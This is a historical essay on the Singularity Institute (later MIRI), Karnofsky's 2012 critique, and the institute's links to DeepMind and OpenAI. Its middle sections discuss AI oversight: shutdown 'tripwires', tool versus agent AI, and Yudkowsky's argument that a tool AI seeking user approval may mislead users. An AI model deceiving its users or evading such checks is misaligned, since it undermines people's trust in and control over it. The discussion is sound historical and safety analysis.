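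Yudkowsky had planned since 2003 to attract talented people with a book on rationality, but he ended up writing it as a blog. In November 2006 Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a site about errors in human reasoning, and Yudkowsky wrote for it at length about reasoning, morality and AI. Readers call these essays the Sequences. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong, a community site on the same subjects, and he finished the Sequences that April. By August 2011 the site had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and readers were meeting in London, New York, Paris and more than twenty other places.

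Yudkowsky reached another audience with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel he published online in instalments from February 2010, in which Harry thinks like a scientist. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across it through this story. His writing clearly brought in money and recruits. Karnofsky would soon raise the question of whether it made anyone more rational.

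Some readers came to work at the institute. It took summer interns from 2008, and in 2009 it started the Visiting Fellows programme, which brought people to live and work with the staff for a few weeks or months. Fellows received room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, and the staff thought it had almost paid for itself in donations. It ended in March 2011, and a summer "Rationality Boot Camp" replaced it.

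People who had been there later disagreed about what the programme was for. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 review, one recalled that it was largely meant to find people for useful roles, including replacements for the existing managers. Another doubted this because the internal points system rewarded conference papers and popularity on LessWrong, but no administrative work except cleaning the house and driving people around. When he offered to help run the organisation, which had just lost a fifth of its budget to theft, someone told him he was "too competent" and should start another business.

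### Research and OpenCog

The institute published little research for an organisation that meant to build a superintelligence. Its 2011 strategic plan names six foundational publications from eleven years, and Yudkowsky wrote four of them alone: *Creating Friendly AI*, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a chapter on AI as a global risk and a paper on decision theory. More people contributed as the Fellows arrived. A list for 2009 has five papers and five talks, but four of the talks were at the institute's own Summit. That year it also launched *The Uncertain Future*, a website where visitors could enter their own estimates about technology and see the resulting forecast.

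Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the institute was too small to do all the necessary research and wanted to "get the ball rolling" for others. This was a sensible aim for an institute with four employees, and far more modest than its 2000 plan to build the decisive machine itself.

The most ambitious technical project the institute supported was OpenCog, an open-source effort to build a general AI, led by Ben Goertzel rather than Yudkowsky. Goertzel became the institute's director of research in September 2007. The institute and his company, Novamente, helped to launch OpenCog in July 2008, and Google paid for eleven students to work on it that summer. Goertzel remained until 2010.

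The institute's support for OpenCog was odd. By 2007 Yudkowsky believed that a general AI without a theory of friendliness would probably kill everyone, and OpenCog was a design for such an AI, which anybody could copy. In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that they avoided patents and products partly because spreading knowledge about how to build general AI could work directly against their mission. Perhaps the leaders never expected OpenCog to get very far, but if they did, they were funding work that they should have opposed by their own reasoning.

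### Karnofsky's case against the argument

Karnofsky's first verdict, in a blog post by GiveWell (2010), was that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off. He still didn't think the institute was a strong choice for a donor. In 2011 he discussed the institute with its staff and then at length with Tallinn, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted the institute to develop safety devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it departed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usefully design such devices so far ahead.

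On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) posted his full review on LessWrong, where he thought everyone interested would see it. He made three objections to the institute's argument.

Karnofsky thought, first, that a superintelligence designed to be friendly would be extremely dangerous. Even if the institute had a formal argument that its AI was safe, and a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The programmers might have specified their values wrongly, or specified them correctly without foreseeing the consequences. Or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that caused no harm until it had changed its surroundings considerably. He quoted a LessWrong user, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky argued that complicated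 plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that the institute's plan could not be tested.

His second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this a tool, and a program that acts on its own results an agent. Both begin in the same way:

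1. Calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*.
2. A tool then explains *A* and its likely effects to the user, while an agent carries *A* out.

If programmers can separate these steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky argued that such a machine has no goal in the world and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. He distinguished it from an "oracle", the institute's term for an AI that answers questions, which he took to be an agent with restricted access to the world. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he thought people should expect general AI to do so too. He thought a tool AI could then help its makers solve the problem of friendliness, and would probably make all earlier work on the subject obsolete.

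Third, he thought the institute's scenario required too many particular things to happen. Specialised programs might transform the world long before a general AI existed, or the distinction between intelligent and friendly might disappear in practice, because programmers usually judge a system's intelligence by whether its answers are useful to people. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

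Together, his two figures imply a less than 1% chance both that the distinction matters and that a carefully designed Friendly AI turns out well. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect would increase the danger because the work encouraged people to build agents.

### His doubts about the organisation

Karnofsky wrote that even someone who accepted the argument should hesitate to trust the institute to act on it. The institute had published an enormous amount without clearly answering any of his three objections. It had few impressive endorsements, and its two most famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views. Its staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of friendliness, and it had let someone steal a large part of its budget.

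Karnofsky's harshest criticism was of the institute's confidence in its own rationality. He had read most of the Sequences and agreed with nearly all of them, but he argued that writing well about rationality does not prove the writer is unusually rational, just as enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player do not prove their author can play. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as a successful business, a major prize or a clear innovation. Without them, he thought, the staff were too quick to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning.

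Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument, as did the institute, whose staff had told him in 2011 that they did not use it. He recommended that donors who cared about human extinction put their money aside in a fund for later use, which he thought would be better for the institute's own mission than a gift to the institute. But he praised its staff for their sincerity and expected some improvement under the new leaders.

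### What the institute answered and what it conceded

Muehlhauser read a draft and said that each complaint was either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in print. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and the institute gave him 13,940 words in three pieces by Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky addressed the question of tools, and his best point concerns the second step, in which the program explains its plan. A driver can judge a route by looking at a map, but if a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a protein to cure cancer, no human can check that the protein will fold as predicted. The program therefore needs a standard for choosing what to tell its users. If the standard is that they should be pleased with the expected result, the program may do best by telling them something false. If it is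 that they should end up with accurate beliefs, the program needs a model of their minds and a definition of accuracy, and an error in either could be dangerous. So building a tool would require much the same skills as building a Friendly AI.

This answers the claim that a tool has no reason to mislead anyone, at least for plans that people cannot check. When people can check a plan, Karnofsky's distinction still offers protection, because they can reject a bad one. Yudkowsky also argued that tools were no more obvious than many other solutions, because McCarthy, Minsky, Good and Vinge had not proposed them. That excuses the institute for not having discussed the idea, but it is irrelevant to whether the idea is good.

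Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful and built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. In the comments on the review, a systems administrator described a more ordinary way that tools become agents. When he automates a job, he first writes a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done the same with language models, which began by answering questions and now carry out long tasks on their own. Tools did come first, as Karnofsky expected. He had also considered that people might rush to build agents in a race for power, but he thought security measures would do more to prevent this than a theory of friendliness.

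On the danger of building a Friendly AI, Muehlhauser agreed that the task was extremely hard and that a team might fail, but he thought not trying would be worse. He said the institute did not depend on a sudden takeoff or on one design. It wanted a team of experts who could judge which research would matter as AI developed. Karnofsky made a fair point in the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* that the broader the mission, the more impressive the organisation had to be.

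The institute conceded much more about itself. Muehlhauser accepted that its arguments were often vague, that it had hardly tried to get endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He denied that rational people must be successful, arguing that rationality predicts success only weakly. He said the staff had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year, and they had neither the money nor the mathematicians.

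Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization, and knew this". The people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Muehlhauser had no management experience, but he read what experts advised, asked people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. When he called the institute's advisors, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Several of his reforms came directly from a beginner's guide to running a charity.

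### The changes of 2012 and 2013

Some of the changes that followed the review had begun before it was published. In its strategic plan of August 2011, the institute proposed handing its rationality training to a separate organisation so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI. It announced that organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, on 8 May 2012, three days before Karnofsky's post. In the same plan, the institute also called for audited accounts and written job descriptions.

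Despite Karnofsky's review, donations rose by about half in 2012 and by another third in 2013. They might have risen faster without it, but the institute never had to operate on the reduced funding that he thought would help it.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit. The sale may account for part of the institute's income from assets in 2012 and 2013, but the published totals are not itemised. The Summit had brought in most of the institute's programme income, which then fell from $295,000 to about $1,000, and the institute's spending dropped by almost half. Michael Anissimov, who had handled its publicity for years, left in January.

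Muehlhauser announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013, according to an entry on the EA Forum. The name suited the new programme and ended the confusion with Singularity University. The mission statement of 2013 put research and advice first, but it still allowed for the institute to build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself "as necessary", which had been its ambition in 2000.

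MIRI describes its research from 2013 to 2018 as work on the mathematical foundations of making AI safe. The first workshop took place earlier, in November 2012. It dealt with how to build a machine that keeps rewriting its own code without changing its goal, a problem the staff had described to Karnofsky the year before. Such a machine has to rely on the reasoning of its next version, but results in logic going back to Kurt Gödel limit how far a formal system can prove its own reasoning sound. Paul Christiano and others tried to get around this limit by having a system assign probabilities to statements about itself instead of proving them.

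The turn to mathematics addressed one of Karnofsky's complaints, because outsiders can check a proof. It did less to answer his objection that the work might be irrelevant, since a correct theorem about idealised reasoners may not apply to the AI that people build. Progress was also slow. The first task in the 2011 plan was to state the open problems clearly. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Yudkowsky said he still needed to describe a number of them as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

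## Did the institute make AI safer or bring it sooner?

The institute never built a seed AI or proved a machine safe, so any effect it had on AI came through the people it influenced. MIRI says that no organisation worked on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem before it did, and that it "has played a central role in building the field". (Alignment is the later name for what Yudkowsky called friendliness.) Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote on 3 February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (quoted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Both claims could be right, because the essays that warned people about superintelligence also presented it as something that could be built.

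The best evidence is what people wrote at the time, and a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI has made a good deal of it public. Accounts that participants gave years later are weaker evidence, since they remember selectively and often have something to defend. Retellings by journalists and reviewers are only as reliable as the participants they draw on.

### DeepMind and the introduction to Thiel

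Of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg had the closest ties to the institute's circle. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, and he argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on the 2008 essays. The institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral research, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. In 2011 he told LessWrong that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

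But Legg did not get this forecast from the institute. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made it more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil. He took it seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where both were researchers, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

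The institute helped Legg and Hassabis find money for DeepMind. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, and Thiel became the company's first investor. This account comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, as retold in the blog post *Book Review*. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the story probably came from someone who was there. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also says Yudkowsky played a role in the introduction, and Altman wrote in his post that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded. These accounts may not be independent, since they could all come from the same two or three people.

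The introduction mattered because few investors took the subject seriously. Thiel already gave money to the institute and had helped to start the Summit. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind in 2010 partly because the investment was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he would invest no more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012. But if Thiel was even roughly right, DeepMind might have found another backer within about two years without the 2010 introduction, provided its founders had not given up by then.

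Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's major donors, played a smaller part in funding DeepMind than many accounts suggest. He says he did not take part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

The institute's ideas are harder to trace at DeepMind than its contacts. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared the belief that a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI, and he imagined a group of elite scientists working on it in a secluded research centre. *The Plan to Singularity* described much the same arrangement, but Mallaby traces Hassabis's version to the Manhattan Project and to the science-fiction hero Ender Wiggin.

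### OpenAI's founding documents

Altman claimed in his post that Yudkowsky got many of OpenAI's people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman knew about the OpenAI claims firsthand, but he was repeating what others had told him about DeepMind. He also had a reason to tease, because two months earlier Yudkowsky had publicly blamed him and his peers for the likely end of the human race.

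The founders' emails, which a LessWrong user collected in *OpenAI email archives*, have a different emphasis. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement" and a board of five that included Musk, Bill Gates and himself. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, the journalist Field's list of the court exhibits.

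Neither the May email nor Field's summary of the June plan mentions Yudkowsky or the institute, but the founders often wrote about Google and DeepMind. Musk first suggested the name "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that they had all feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that Musk was now asking for the same kind of power.

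Altman's reasoning in May 2015 resembles Yudkowsky's in 2000, when Yudkowsky argued that nobody could stop the technology and that the right people therefore had to build it first. By 2015, however, Yudkowsky had spent more than ten years arguing that nobody should build it before they knew how to make it safe. If OpenAI's founders learned from him, they combined his later fears with his earlier strategy. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that they did, since anyone who wants to build something dangerous can think of this argument on their own.

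Altman's blog is better evidence of a link. Early in 2015, before he wrote to Musk, he published two posts on machine intelligence. He called the superhuman kind probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, among others, for reading drafts. A commenter on the email archive adds that Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's book and met him that year. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to the other founders about an essay by Scott Alexander, a blogger from the LessWrong community, which warned that open publication would be dangerous if AI had a hard takeoff. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI.

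These documents support Altman's claim that the institute's circle got OpenAI's people interested. The claim that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision itself still depends on Altman's word.

Musk gave another account in April 2026, when he testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital minds (Fortune, 2026). Musk's biographer dates the quarrel to 2013, two years before OpenAI, so it can hardly have been the only cause. Musk also said that he would have created a non-profit of this kind on his own (Robertson, 2026). He had an interest in saying so, because he was accusing the others of taking a charity that he had made possible. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that he sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), but the verdict doesn't show why the founders started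 OpenAI.

Even if Musk and Altman founded OpenAI mainly out of fear of Google, the institute would still have had a part in its founding, because the rival they feared most was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In that case, Yudkowsky may have done more to bring OpenAI about by introducing two of DeepMind's founders to an investor than by anything he wrote. The introduction was certainly not enough by itself. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind and lost to Google, and according to Mallaby he was still bitter about it a year later.

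### The textbook, Bostrom and the funders

Most of the evidence for the institute's influence on scholarship is in print. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. They cited Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness in from the start and expect their own designs to have flaws. Norvig had spoken at the Summit two years earlier. The passage was brief in a book of more than a thousand pages, but it introduced the idea to students who would never have read LessWrong.

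In the first edition of their textbook, from 1995, Russell and Norvig had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded, so Russell did not need the institute to raise the subject. Yudkowsky was then fifteen or sixteen and had not yet written about the Singularity. The institute seems to have given Russell and Norvig a more definite problem to describe, and Russell later became one of the best-known academics working on it.

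Bostrom's case is similar. He would very likely have written a book about superintelligence without the Singularity Institute, since he had criticised Vinge's ideas in 1998, written about the subject since then and set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. But *Superintelligence* (2014) would have been a different book. In it Bostrom cites Yudkowsky often, discusses Coherent Extrapolated Volition at length, and shares the Singularity Institute's view that a good outcome depends on solving the problem of goals in advance. The book brought the institute's warning to scholars and to Altman, who recommended it and was about to start an AI company.

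In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* names MIRI as co-organiser and calls the conference pivotal in bringing mainstream attention to the risks. Musk then gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and by December he had helped to launch OpenAI.

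Open Philanthropy then began to fund MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, who led it at the time, had advised donors against the institute in 2012 but later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017, a further grant in 2019 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Excluding the 2019 grant, these total almost $12 million. The 2017 grant alone was more than twice MIRI's income for 2013.

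These grants show that a careful critic came to think MIRI worth supporting, but MIRI may not have been what changed his mind, since he had also been talking to AI researchers outside it. Concern about AI risk also led Open Philanthropy to grant OpenAI $30 million in 2017, about two and a half times the $12 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. That September Altman told a colleague of Musk's that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan to turn OpenAI into a business and might give more if it stayed a non-profit, according to notes that Field describes. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how OpenAI handled the danger, but the money also helped a young laboratory compete with Google.

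MIRI tried to avoid helping anyone build AI faster. In 2018 it stopped publishing most of its research by default, for fear of misuse. Secrecy made it less likely that MIRI would accidentally speed up AI development, but other safety researchers could not build on the unpublished work.

### Causes outside the institute

Progress in machine learning owed almost nothing to the institute's technical work. Google began a large neural-network project in 2011. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on graphics chips, and the big technology companies started competing to hire researchers like them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Yudkowsky had expected a hand-written seed AI, and MIRI in these years was proving theorems about idealised reasoners. If the institute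 made AI arrive sooner, it did so by influencing where money and talent went.

Better networks and cheaper chips would also have given companies reason to pursue AI even if no one had heard of a Singularity. Google outbid Musk for DeepMind, and Facebook offered even more than Google. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer is not convinced, because most of the book's evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started one for their own reasons. Readers of the OpenAI emails disagree about this too. One thinks "history turned on a knife edge" and that a clearer conversation between Musk and Page might have prevented much harm. Another thinks people like Musk want to do the most important thing themselves, and that he would have found some other complaint about his rivals. The second reader has the better argument. Musk accused Page of indifference to humanity,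 Hassabis of wanting to rule it and, later, OpenAI of betraying it, and each time he wanted his own laboratory.

In 2008 and 2009, Eric Horvitz, president of the main American association for AI, convened a panel of established researchers on long-term AI futures. The panel is the obvious test of what would have happened to AI safety without the institute. Its members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but they recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

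So the profession could take up the question, but it mostly concluded that there was little to worry about. This doesn't clearly show what the profession would have done without the singularitarians, because they had helped to provoke the panel. Horvitz told the *New York Times* that technologists had been offering almost religious visions of the future, and he thought computer scientists should respond. Without the singularitarians, the panel might not have met, or it might have met later and been less anxious to seem sober.

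Other researchers came to share the worry independently, and some took a long time. In *The Infinity Machine*, Bostrom asks Hinton why he does research that he expects governments to misuse, and Hinton replies that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent people in the field, had dismissed forecasts like Legg's. TIME reports that both abruptly changed their minds in 2023 and predicted human-level AI within five to twenty years. Language models apparently convinced them, after the institute's arguments had been available for years and had not. By then there was already a literature on the subject, and Yudkowsky and colleagues list Bengio among those who later praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

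MIRI itself credits ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, with starting a much wider discussion of extinction. The release also sped up the race between AI companies. According to Mallaby, they had been fairly cautious about releasing new models, but OpenAI hurried this one out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Five months after his competitors found a mass audience, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". The largest gain in public awareness and much of the acceleration thus came from one product, and the institute had little direct part in either.

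The institute contributed indirectly to how chatbots are trained. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had worked on the institute's problem of how a machine could trust its successors, published a method with Legg and others for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They meant it as a step towards AI that does what people want, and it worked well enough for OpenAI to use it in making ChatGPT. A model trained this way follows instructions and is less likely to be offensive, which makes it somewhat safer and also much easier to sell, so the research is hard to classify as only making AI safer or only bringing it sooner.

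### What would have happened otherwise

| Event | Best evidence of the institute's part | Likely course without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind finds an investor, 2010 | A retelling, probably from a participant | A delay of up to two years or so, or no DeepMind |
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Altman's statement of 2023, with support from his posts of 2015 | Something similar, if Google had DeepMind |
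| Friendly AI in the textbook, 2009 | The printed text | The same question without Yudkowsky's answer |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | The printed text | A similar book with less about how to choose an AI's goals |
| Wide public debate, 2023 | MIRI, which credits ChatGPT | Much the same debate, with fewer prepared arguments |

The two verdicts differ on how many years the institute brought forward the start of serious safety research (*F*) and the arrival of superintelligence (*A*). The time researchers have to prepare changed by *F* − *A* years. Suppose research began in earnest in 2014 and, without the institute, Russell or Horvitz would have got it going in 2017. Then *F* is three, and researchers gained a year if the institute hastened superintelligence by two years, or lost a year if by four.

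The calculation changes if nobody would have started work on safety until a product like ChatGPT alarmed them. In that case, slower progress would have delayed the alarm and superintelligence by the same number of years. *A* then drops out, and the institute gave researchers eight extra years, from 2014 to 2022, however much it hastened AI. This is the strongest argument for the view that the institute founded a field that would otherwise have started late. It holds only if nobody else would have acted in those eight years, which is doubtful, since Russell had been asking the question since 1995 and Legg had taken the danger seriously before he founded DeepMind.

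Some years of research are also worth more than others. Until about 2020 researchers had no powerful language models to study, and much of MIRI's work from that time has no clear use in today's systems. MIRI says its leaders became pessimistic in 2020 about whether their research, or the field's, would succeed in time. It now writes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". A group campaigning for a halt has reason to call the situation an emergency, but no obvious reason to belittle its own work, so the admission of failure is credible. But the admission is incomplete, because MIRI's published history of itself doesn't mention DeepMind or OpenAI, and so doesn't address the more serious charge that MIRI helped to start the race.

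One can defend even the introduction to Thiel. If large companies were bound to build powerful AI, it may be better that the founders of the leading laboratories had thought about the danger. Legg has led a technical safety team at DeepMind, and Altman made safety part of his first plan. Google, Facebook or a hedge fund might not have done the same. But concern about the danger did not stop these founders from racing, and some raced because of it, since each thought the others could not be trusted with powerful AI.

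### Evidence that would separate the verdicts

DeepMind's records from 2010 would help estimate *A*. If Hassabis and Legg approached twenty investors and only Thiel said yes, Yudkowsky's introduction was probably decisive. If two others were ready to invest, the introduction saved them a few months. Thiel could also say how much he relied on the institute's opinion of the founders.

In OpenAI's case, the most useful documents would be Altman's and Musk's messages from the year before May 2015. They would show whether Altman already wanted to build AGI before he read Bostrom and talked to people at MIRI. The trial was about promises the founders made to one another later, so neither side had much reason to look for these messages.

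Researchers could learn more about *F* by asking everyone who published on AI safety between 2014 and 2020 what first persuaded them to work on it, and checking the answers against dated records such as forum accounts and job applications. If most were persuaded by Yudkowsky's essays or the institute's workshops, the field would probably have been much smaller without him. If they mostly name Russell, or problems they ran into in their own research, it would have developed anyway.

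The same survey should go to the early staff of DeepMind and OpenAI who worked on making models more capable. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", but "many" could mean five people or fifty. If Yudkowsky's essays led more people to build AI than to work on making it safe, Altman's verdict would be a good deal more plausible than MIRI's.
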